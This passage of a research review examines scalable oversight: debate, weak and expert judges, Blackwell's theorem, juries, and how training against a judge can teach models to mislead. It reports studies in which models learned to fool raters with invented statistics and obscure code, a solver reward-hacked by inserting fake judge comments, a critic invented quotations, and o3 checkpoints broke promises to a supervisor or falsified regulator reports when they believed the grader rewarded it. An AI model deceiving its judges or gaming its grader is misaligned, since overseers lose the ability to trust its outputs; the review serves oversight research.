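In a reply to the update, Julian Michael, who led the science-fiction study, objected that a critic who is free to agree makes this a grader with extra help, not an adversarial debate. He also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because consultancy makes judges more inclined to say yes. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format isn't adversarial, but showed that balanced accuracy also rose, by 13 to 14 points in the three successful pairings from May. The first objection matters more for research on deception, because an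 experiment in which the critic tries to be right can't show what would happen if the critic tried to mislead the judge.

### As the ability gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how a weaker model's chances of successfully overseeing a system fall as that system becomes stronger. They measured general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, and used four games: debate, the hidden-role game Mafia, a game about backdoors in code, and Wargames. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if trusted models oversaw a stronger model, which then became the trusted overseer of the next.

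At a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess gives the weaker player an expected score of about 9%, the success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the backdoor game and 9.4% for Wargames. All four rates fell further as the overseen system became stronger.

The differences between games matter as much as the decline. With the same gap in general ability, the overseer succeeded about five times as often in debate as in the backdoor game. An evaluator who knows only that a judge is weaker than the system it judges can't predict how often the judge will fail. Even in debate, the most favourable game, oversight failed nearly half the time, which is far too often for it to be the only safeguard.

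### Checking in place of knowing

A judge can sometimes make up for limited ability by checking a claim in small pieces. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who receives a long schedule from an AI system. The organiser couldn't have produced the schedule, but can pick a requirement at random and check it against the records of speakers and rooms.

How well this works depends on how many requirements are broken. Suppose 20 out of 200 are broken. If every check is done properly, 29 random checks have less than a 5% chance of missing all the conflicts. If only one requirement is broken, even 200 random checks, with repeats allowed, miss it about 37% of the time, whereas checking each requirement once would find it with the same number of checks. Random checks therefore offer little protection against a system that hides one serious error in a long, otherwise accurate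 report.

Some claims are structured so that even a single error is easy to catch. To check whether C is the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B, a judge can choose a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. Five checks, each with a new random column, leave at most a 1 in 32 chance of accepting a wrong product. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and columns takes about a billion multiplications by the usual method, while each check takes about three million steps.

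These checks make up for a lack of ability, but the judge still needs reliable facts to check against. The organiser needs accurate records, and the person checking the product needs the real A and B. If the system supplies false records or a false A or B, every check can pass.

People may also do the checks badly. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges sometimes caught invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined result was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues' own simulations used only language models, so they don't show how reliably people would carry out the checks. The theory applies only to claims with a definite truth value and to checks with a known chance of exposing a false one. It would be hard to find such a check for the claim that a research plan is promising.

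Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, go furthest in replacing the reader's knowledge with automated checking. A reader who trusts the program doesn't have to follow the proof. But the formal theorem may not match the original claim, as Zhang and colleagues note.

Suppose an AI system proves that a sorting program is correct, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, because the statement doesn't also require the output to contain the same items as the input. The proof assistant will accept a valid proof of this incomplete statement, so someone who knows what sorting means still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. That is usually much less work than following the whole proof.

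## Do results from one kind of judge hold for another?

Physicians are expensive to recruit, so a developer that has tested a chatbot on survey participants may want to use those results to infer whether physicians are safe with it too. One way to do this is to assume that a judge who knows more is never easier to mislead than one who knows less. If so, a system that can't fool laypeople can't fool experts or, equivalently, a system that fools experts also fools laypeople. A single system that misled experts but not laypeople would refute both conclusions.

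The argument needs four premises:

1. The better-informed judge knows everything the other judge knows, and something more.
2. The extra knowledge is true, and the judge draws the right conclusions from it.
3. The judge has a realistic idea of how often the system says false things.
4. The system says the same thing to both judges.

Even if all four hold, the argument doesn't show which of two systems is worse. In the invented hospital example, the physician accepted fewer false answers from each system than the naive rater did, but the two disagreed about which system was more misleading.

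### What Blackwell's theorem guarantees

The best support for the argument is a theorem that the American statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. It compares two sources of information about some unknown fact w. One source, with output s, is at least as informative as another, with output t, if someone who has s could imitate t by discarding detail or adding random noise:

P(t | w) = Σ M(t | s) × P(s | w)

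M(t | s) is the chance of turning s into t, and it must not depend on w. Blackwell proved that this condition holds exactly when every ideal reasoner expects to do at least as well with the richer source, whatever their starting beliefs and the stakes. One direction is easy to prove, because someone with the richer source can discard the extra detail and act as they would have without it.

The other half of the theorem is that each source is better for some decisions if neither can imitate the other. The theorem therefore doesn't rank a physician and a statistician who notice different flaws in a trial report.

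Suppose that 60% of a system's reports on drug trials are false, and that its judges know this rate. A lay reader who can't tell the reports apart does best by rejecting them all, and is right 60% of the time. A physician notices something odd in 60% of the false reports and 10% of the true ones. A report in which the physician notices nothing odd is true with probability 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.24) = 60%, and one in which the physician notices something odd is false with probability 90%. The physician therefore accepts the reports that seem normal, rejects the others, and is right 72% of the time.

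The theorem holds here, since the physician's 72% is better than the lay reader's 60%. It covers the judge's overall expected result, which also counts true reports wrongly rejected. But the lay reader accepts none of the false reports, and the physician accepts 40% of them. The physician knows enough to make accepting some reports worthwhile, and some of the accepted reports are false. Knowing more can therefore raise the false acceptance rate, even for an ideal judge.

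### Judges who misread what they know

Real judges can also do worse overall. Suppose that 80% of the true reports and 80% of the false ones contain a correctly formatted confidence interval. An ideal reasoner would ignore the interval because it is equally common in both. A physician who treats it as a sign of competence accepts 80% of all reports and is right only 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% of the time. The lay reader, who doesn't recognise a confidence interval, still scores 60%.

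The theorem assumes that judges know how much each clue is worth. Experts learn in training what a competent report looks like, but a language model can write a report that looks competent whether or not its content is true.

### Systems that adapt to the judge

Even perfect reasoning doesn't protect a judge if the system adapts what it says to what the judge knows. Suppose an AI shopping assistant earns the same commission on either of two laptops, and nothing if the customer leaves without buying. Only one laptop suits the customer; each is equally likely to be that one, and the assistant knows which it is. The suitable laptop is worth $100 more to the customer than its price, and the other is worth $40 less. The assistant gains nothing by misleading a customer who will buy whatever it recommends, so we can assume it advises such a customer honestly.

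Now suppose laptop A has a faulty battery, which makes it worth $10 less than its price even to a customer it would otherwise suit.

| Customer | Advice | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the fault | Honest | ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = $45 |
| Knows about the fault | Honest | ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = $50 |
| Knows about the fault | Always "buy B" | ½ × 100 + ½ × (−40) = $30 |

If the advice stays honest, knowing about the fault is worth $5, as the theorem requires. But an informed customer never buys A, so honest advice would lose the assistant half its sales. If the assistant can tell that the customer knows, it will recommend B every time. The customer can foresee this but still does better on average by buying B than by buying nothing, and so ends up $15 worse off for knowing about the fault.

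Knowing an extra fact can't leave an ideal judge worse off when the system gains exactly what the judge loses, because the judge could always act as if it didn't know it. The extra fact can hurt the judge when their interests partly overlap, as a shop's and a customer's do.

### More information, and more confidence in wrong answers

Several experiments test whether people use extra knowledge well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online.

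GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, so participants would have scored 75% by always agreeing with it. They scored 74%, and those who also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check scored 73%. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, whereas useful research should on average make an ideal reasoner less confident in a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants gained confidence in the whole answer whenever they found support for any of its claims.

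Participants with medical, legal or invented-language experience did not do significantly better. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, because the analysis measured the effect of each kind of experience across all the questions. If lawyers did better only on the legal questions, their results on the other questions would have diluted the effect.

Another ten people answered the questions without AI help. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied about two to three times as much. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, but GPT-4's answers may have pulled both strong and weak judges towards its own accuracy. If so, judges can look interchangeable in a test because they all defer to the system.

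Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outscored both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. If so, people and the model each had knowledge the other lacked, and the advantage of working together would shrink as models became more knowledgeable, even if people's judgment stayed the same.

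### Tricks that work on people who know about them

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric sways judges who see both sides. They generated 68 debates from four detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both had equal access to the evidence. In 64 of the debates, one side used a trick: returning repeatedly to a fact from its opening, arguing fallaciously, using technical jargon, or arguing at greater length. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect.

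The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The effect of any single trick could be due to chance. Length had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but the longer speeches also contained an extra reason with supporting facts. A sensible judge might have given that reason some weight, so some of the shift may not have been a mistake.

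People who were familiar with a trick were not measurably less likely to be fooled by it. Experience judging or taking part in debates didn't make people more accurate either. People who knew detective stories well were right less often than those who didn't (42% against 58%), but the difference was barely statistically significant and was one of many comparisons.

People who correctly named the side using a trick had chosen that side less often than others had (48% against 63%), but they were no more likely to have identified the culprit. They named the side after giving their verdict, so they may have been finding fault with the side they had already rejected.

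Half of the 68 human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19, and half were sceptical. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued against a judge's correct answer. Judges with mainstream views kept the correct answer in 39.5% of these sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

Those figures come from 76 and 64 sessions, and many judges took part in several. Across all the single-adviser sessions, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Still, having more accurate general beliefs did not visibly protect judges from bad advice. Sceptics may have been harder to persuade because they distrusted the adviser, which would protect them even if they knew nothing about the subject. When two AI systems debated the claims, the groups scored almost the same, at 71% and 69%.

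### People and models before the same debates

Carro and colleagues compared people and language models as judges of debates about the study's ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. Judges chose one of the two statements before reading the debate and again afterwards. The table gives the results for people and for models without an assigned belief.

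| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Debate improved people's accuracy the most, but they were still less accurate than every model in the table except Gemma.

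The project involved 507 people, but the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from the 92 who judged a debate alone. They began below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of their gain may have occurred because their initial accuracy was low by chance. Adding the people who read a debate and gave a verdict before joining a group discussion brings the total to 324 and reduces the gain to about 10 points, from 48% to 59%. Among 80 people who questioned a single adviser instead, accuracy fell from 51% to 49% while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

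Some errors by the smaller models came from the order of the arguments. Carro and colleagues presented each debate in both orders. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect when tested with assigned beliefs.

People in the detective experiment also did better when the truthful side spoke first, by 63% to 41%. But each story had a fixed speaking order, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two, so Liu and colleagues can't separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories.

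### Why the COVID-19 results look different

The COVID-19 experiment seems to favour model judges. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, up from 63.2%. GPT-4o scored 69.8% as an ordinary judge and 78.5% when its prompt included a human participant's demographic profile and COVID-19 views.

Part of the disagreement with Carro and colleagues comes from comparing gains with final scores. The 78.5% is a final score, so it doesn't show how much the debate helped the model. The model judges that gained nothing from the science debates often had high final scores too.

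The subject also mattered. GPT-4o judged debates in both experiments without an assigned belief, scoring 85% on the scientific developments and 70% on the COVID-19 claims. The scientific facts were probably in its training data, so a debate could do little to help it and could confuse it. The COVID-19 claims came from a dataset checked against journal articles, and many depended on details. The debaters in the COVID-19 experiment, unlike those in the science experiment, also had reference sources to cite, so they could tell a judge something new, as debaters do when only they can read the text.

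The two experiments also gave their model judges very different beliefs. Carro and colleagues told half of them something false that pointed to the wrong answer, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Given such a claim, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13% of the time before a debate and 8% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. People who held the false belief themselves improved from 20% to 44%, though that change was not significant on its own after correction for multiple tests.

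A model that keeps its assigned belief may be following instructions rather than resisting evidence. Its prompt had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and models may weigh those instructions differently. The COVID-19 profiles were less restrictive. A general opinion about masks doesn't settle whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones, so the model could still use what it had learned in training. It is unclear why the profiles improved its accuracy.

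The answer key is another problem, because Carro and colleagues wrote the science statements themselves without having experts in each field check them. One general statement they count as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". A specialist who knows how far the field is from printing a working heart might reject it, and would then be classed as misinformed.

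Judges with similar scores can also make different mistakes. In the COVID-19 debates, people and the ordinary GPT-4o judge were each right about 70% of the time, but they gave the same verdict in only 67.9% of cases. If those scores apply to the same sessions, GPT-4o was right in about half of the sessions that people got wrong. Adding the human profiles made GPT-4o more accurate but didn't bring its verdicts closer to people's, as they then agreed in 66.1% of cases.

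The experiment also included a small test of debaters adapting to the judge. The model judges scored 78.5% when the debaters knew the judge's profile and 77.3% when they didn't. But both debaters could adapt, so the truthful one may have cancelled out whatever the other gained. The comparison doesn't show what a single misleading adviser could do with the same information.

### Panels of people and panels of copies

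Combining judges gives different results for people and for copies of a model. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took a majority vote in each. The groups' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, assigned a mixture of true and false beliefs, went from 51% to 54%, which could be chance, and seven copies did not do significantly better. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, which voting can't correct.

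Discussion didn't improve the accuracy of all-human groups, which went from 63% to 62%. Panels of identical models tended to conform. In panels of three, copies in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to the right one 17.7% of the time. That gap could be due to chance, but panels of seven showed the same pattern, at 16.5% and 8.6%.

The pattern reversed in panels of different models. With seven judges, 11.1% of those in a correct minority gave in to the majority, compared with 27.8% of those in a mistaken minority. The judges in these mixed panels also had different demographic profiles, so the improvement can't be attributed to the mix of models alone. None of these panels included people, so the results don't show that a lone human juror who is right will tend to give in.

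### Which results carry over

Evidence supports some limited transfer of results between judges. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices did, so long practice at the task can lower error rates, at least when the wrong suggestions are honest mistakes. Replacing one ordinary model judge with another mostly preserved the ranking of persuaders on a given task. People also did better after hearing two sides than after hearing a single adviser, both on unfamiliar science and COVID-19.

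A weakness found in model judges can also point to one in people. Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that moved at least one of six model judges towards the side using them and moved none away, and these tricks also swayed people. But the experiment did not test people on tricks that had failed on the models, so it can't show whether the screening helped to find ones that work on people.

Such a warning also doesn't establish a rate, because the models differed so much on identical text. In a story about a missing quarterback, GPT-5.4 switched to the innocent suspect in all eight debates where that suspect's accuser used a trick, while Gemini 3.1 Pro named the real culprit every time.

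A procedure that helps people may do nothing for a model judge, or make it worse. A judge's accuracy on one subject doesn't predict its accuracy on another, as GPT-4o's two scores show. Confident verdicts aren't necessarily reliable either. In the science debates, people who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in that analysis. But in the detective debates, the most confident people were right less than half the time. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were assigned a false belief, their confidence was higher for answers that fitted the belief than for correct ones.

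None of these experiments found a system that misled experts without misleading laypeople, but none was designed to look for one. The experts mostly faced unintentional errors, and no system wrote separate misleading explanations for specialists and the public. A direct test would have a model write both versions for the same false claims, then show each version to physicians and to laypeople. It would also mix in true claims and include a control group that saw no explanations. If physicians accepted more false claims from the version written for them than laypeople accepted from either version, without also accepting more true ones, the claim that knowledge always protects people from being misled would be wrong in practice as well as in theory.

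## What changes when a system is trained against its judge?

In most of the experiments so far, the system did not learn from the judge's verdicts. Commercial language models do learn from such verdicts through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that the judge scores highly, including any false claims the judge accepts. Feedback from an uninformed judge can make an answer worse in a single round of revision, and training repeats that feedback many times.

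The judge's average error rate is a poor predictor of the outcome of training, because it depends on which questions come up, and training changes them.

### A judge who is wrong 2% of the time

Suppose an AI system summarises drug trials, and each summary answers one question about the trial. A reviewer judges claims correctly on 98% of questions. The other 2% are about patients who dropped out, and on those the reviewer accepts any claim. The system can choose which question to write about, and at first it does so at random. On ordinary questions, 60% of its claims are true, and the reviewer approves those and rejects the rest. Its claims about dropouts are all false, but the reviewer approves them all.

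Assume that each round of training makes a kind of summary more or less common in proportion to its approval rate. After n rounds,

odds of a summary about dropouts = (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 ÷ 0.6)ⁿ

| Rounds of training | Summaries about dropouts | Summaries approved | Summaries that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 61% | 59% |
| 5 | 21% | 68% | 48% |
| 10 | 77% | 91% | 14% |

The reviewer hasn't changed. Anyone who tests the reviewer on randomly chosen questions will still find an error rate of 2%, but the reviewer is now wrong about 77% of what the system writes.

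A more capable system takes longer to reach this point. If its claims about ordinary questions were true 95% of the time, the same shift would take about 100 rounds, because honest work would get nearly as much approval as the false claims.

A low average error rate offers some protection if something limits how far the system can change the mix of questions. If training can make no question more than k times as common as before, the reviewer's error rate can't exceed k × 2%. That limit is 10% when k is 5, but it reaches 100% and offers no protection when k is 50.

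The system can exploit only errors that follow a pattern, since it can't predict a reviewer's random slips. Many human errors follow patterns. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) points out that an irrelevant extra option can shift people's preferences, that an initial number skews their estimates, and that they often stop searching early. The paper says these distortions contaminate the human feedback that developers use to train AI systems.

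### Errors in unknown places

Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate, gave the problem a formal version in 2025. A debate can break a large question into small ones and consult a person only on those. Let H(x) be the person's answer to question x. Irving assumes that

P(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε when x is drawn from μ

where μ is some distribution of questions and ε is a small number, such as 0.02. Nobody knows which questions the person gets wrong.

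In Irving's proposed remedy, one debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may choose any set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ and replace the person's answers to them with any others. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the statement would survive errors on any set of that size.

Suppose Alice's argument that a drug is safe depends entirely on a reviewer's reading of one scan. Bob can win by replacing that reading. If blood tests and follow-up records each support the claim separately, Bob has to replace the answers about all of them, which may take more replacements than the rule allows. The rule therefore makes Alice rely on several independent lines of evidence. It also leads to the rejection of true claims that have only one, so it lowers the false acceptance rate partly by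 rejecting more true claims.

But the limit may not restrain Bob much, because it is a share of all questions, not of the questions in the debate. For example, a judge might always know whether a computer program will eventually stop. A debate about one program involves a tiny fraction of all possible programs, so Bob could replace every relevant answer. Alice could then win only by proving the claim without the judge's help.

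The choice of μ is also a problem. If μ covers the questions people normally face, trained debaters may learn to ask strange ones, nearly all of them among the small fraction that people get wrong. Researchers could instead use the questions the debaters actually ask, which are in the transcripts. But they would then need to know how often people are wrong about those questions, which may have no answer key. A larger team of experts with more time could answer a sample of them as a partial check.

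Bob also can't write out a list of all the questions to replace. Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob that decides, one question at a time, whether to replace the answer. Researchers would sample questions from μ to check that the copy doesn't replace answers too often. The copy would need a good strategy before the debate began, and it isn't clear how to give it one.

### Three judges for the same answers

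*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF, a standard training method, makes models better at misleading people. Its 7-billion-parameter models are long out of date, but few studies since have compared three judges so directly.

| Judge | Reading questions | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the correct answer | Three to five people with no time limit | An average of 34 tests per problem |
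| Human raters | 3 minutes, with the passage in front of them | 10 minutes, able to run the program |
| Automatic judge used in training | A model trained on human ratings | The two easiest tests |

For the reading questions, a model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two automatic judges. One was trained on people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other on users' comparisons of chatbot replies from the website Chatbot Arena. Human raters then judged outputs from before and after the model's training without knowing which were which.

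| Task and automatic judge | Rise in human approval | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. False acceptance rose by 24.1 points on reading questions with the first judge and by 18.3 points on programs. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increases.

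Nobody told the models to mislead anyone, but after training, the reading model was better at inventing statistics and argued consistently for its wrong answers. The earlier version had sometimes ended up defending the other option. The programs became harder to read, so raters had to rely on running tests. In one case, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test its rater wrote. The later program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the rater wrote.

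A system trained against an automatic judge could learn to mislead people because the judge and the people checked its work in similar ways. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers imitated this by choosing the two easiest tests for the judge. The judge's verdicts correlated with human ones at 0.59, nearly as well as the raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). Developers want an automatic judge that agrees with people, but if it agrees with them even when they are wrong, a system that learns to fool the judge will also learn to fool them.

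Most of the 35 raters who judged reading questions described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, and the researchers had dismissed applicants who did badly in a trial. The ten who judged programs were experienced in Python. The reading raters had the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, it was too long to read carefully in three minutes. They seem to have lacked time more than information or skill. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the raters' ability, so the experiment can't show how much more time or greater skill would have helped. Raters spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 for earlier ones) and still made more mistakes.

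A control experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that the rise in false acceptance came from the automatic judge rather than from reinforcement learning in general. When they rewarded only correct answers, the models became more accurate, and false acceptance rose much less.

Models deliberately trained to deceive may be poor substitutes for ones that learn to mislead in this way. In earlier work, researchers trained a model to write flawed code in response to a trigger, and a detector that used the model's internal states identified that code with an AUROC of 0.993. A similar detector did little better than guessing on the programs in this study.

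### Training against an opponent

If a system learns to exploit a judge's errors, a developer could reward a second system for exposing them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics problems like those in school competitions, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning with an AI judge. The solver was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed.

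In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, and the judge saw the critic's objections too. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. The researchers kept the correct answers out of this training and used them only to measure accuracy.

In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. It learned to add comments written as if by the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all cases by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

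With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held up after reaching its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap, although that is only about two percentage points. The stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

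The result depended on restricting the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave the critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end with the players exploiting the judge unless developers restrict them.

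A weaker judge was easier to exploit. When the judge could not reason before its verdict and had to respond in under 50 words, the critic learned to invent quotations and falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy.

A critic that can identify a wrong solution may still fail to convince the judge. In one experiment, a model learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for correct verdicts, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from.

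Debate training overcame some deliberate dishonesty. When the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, it gradually learned to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The baseline recovered in the same way before it began to exploit the judge. There is less reason to expect this recovery where honest work rarely earns approval.

All these experiments used math problems with a single correct answer. The judge and the solver were also closely related models, so the gap between them may differ from the gap between people and a much more capable system.

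### Systems that side with their grader

Besides learning one judge's weaknesses, a system may learn the broader strategy of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. This is hard to detect while the grader rewards what the developers want, because a system that follows the grader and one that follows the developers behave identically.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the automatic grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while the leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They then compared the copies' behaviour to measure how strongly the model followed the grader.

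The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
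|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second task, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding tests. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training. That makes it less likely that the later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

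The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. The method needs more validation. When the researchers applied it to a model they had trained to favour users, it wrongly indicated that the model favoured the grader on three of the four tests, perhaps because that training had not fully worked. None of the o3 versions was the finished product, so the percentages don't describe what o3's users encountered.

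The late version is hard to test for honesty. An evaluator who saw it only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty would record a 9% rate of broken promises and might call the model trustworthy. Models can also recognise tests of this tendency. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a user and a grader as a test and took the user's side.

Adding a lie detector to training doesn't remove the difficulty. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that flag suspicious answers while developers label training data. A system might learn to satisfy such a detector as it would any other judge.

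### Would a jury help?

If a single judge has exploitable weaknesses, using several may compensate for them. The classic argument comes from the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet, who showed that if jurors judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. But if each juror is right less than half the time, enlarging the jury makes a wrong verdict more likely, as *Violations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* notes.

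A jury can satisfy Condorcet's condition on average but fail it on the questions that training steers a system toward. Suppose each juror is right 98% of the time overall but wrong 60% of the time on questions about dropouts. On those questions, the majority vote is wrong 65% of the time with three jurors and 75% of the time with eleven.

The best case for a jury is that its members have different weaknesses. Suppose three reviewers are each wrong about 2% of questions, and each one's mistakes fall independently of the others'. At least two of them are then wrong about

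3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%

of questions. The average error is about 17 times lower than one reviewer's. But under the training rule in the earlier example, the system would reach the point where 77% of its summaries exploit the jury in round 16 instead of round 10. Each round multiplies the odds of a winning trick, so making it rarer at the start only delays its spread. A jury protects better if its shared mistakes are so rare that the system never comes across one, because training can't reward what the system never tries.

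Real jurors share more mistakes than this. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in training. Professional experience doesn't necessarily remove these weaknesses. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that even trained judges are prone to hindsight bias and errors in statistical reasoning.

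A formula in *SLMJury* (2026) shows how much shared mistakes cost. If ρ is the average correlation between jurors' errors, a jury of K members reduces random variation only as much as this number of independent jurors would:

K ÷ (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the model judges' errors were correlated (ρ = 0.39), so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with the roughly 94% that Condorcet's theorem predicted for nine independent judges.

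*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that debate and similar methods also lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. It covers research tasks with no clear test of success, where people's approval doesn't show that the work is correct. If several reviewers approve such work because they share an assumption, counting their votes will make the evidence look stronger than it is.

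In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five weaknesses of human supervision: biased judgment, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would otherwise have happened, and too little expertise to verify the work. Extra jurors can most obviously help with attention, by dividing up a long report, but they can't supply expertise that none of them has.

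### Comparing the test's judge with the training judge

A report on a test of deception or persuasion should state who or what scored the system during training, and how closely the test's judges resemble those scorers in knowledge, time and tools. If a developer trains a chatbot on ratings by people who spend a minute on each answer, the training will tend to favour false answers that such people accept. Even if physicians given an hour catch most of these answers in the test, a hurried user may miss them.

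Training and testing with the same kind of raters gives a better estimate for that user, as long as someone else supplies the correct answers. Without an answer key, a high approval rating could mean that the chatbot became more accurate or that it learned what the raters like. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment would have reported an improvement in all three cases.

A judge kept out of training is usefully independent only if it also checks the work differently from the training judge, for instance by reading the whole passage or trying unusual inputs. Those raters had not scored the models during training, but they were still misled because the automatic judge worked in similar ways. The untimed readers and the full set of tests exposed the problem because they checked the work more thoroughly.

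Developers can also copy the study's comparison by taking questions that the system gets wrong both before and after training and measuring false acceptance for each version. Outside evaluators usually can't, because they seldom have the earlier version. Developers would need to repeat the measurement whenever training resumed.
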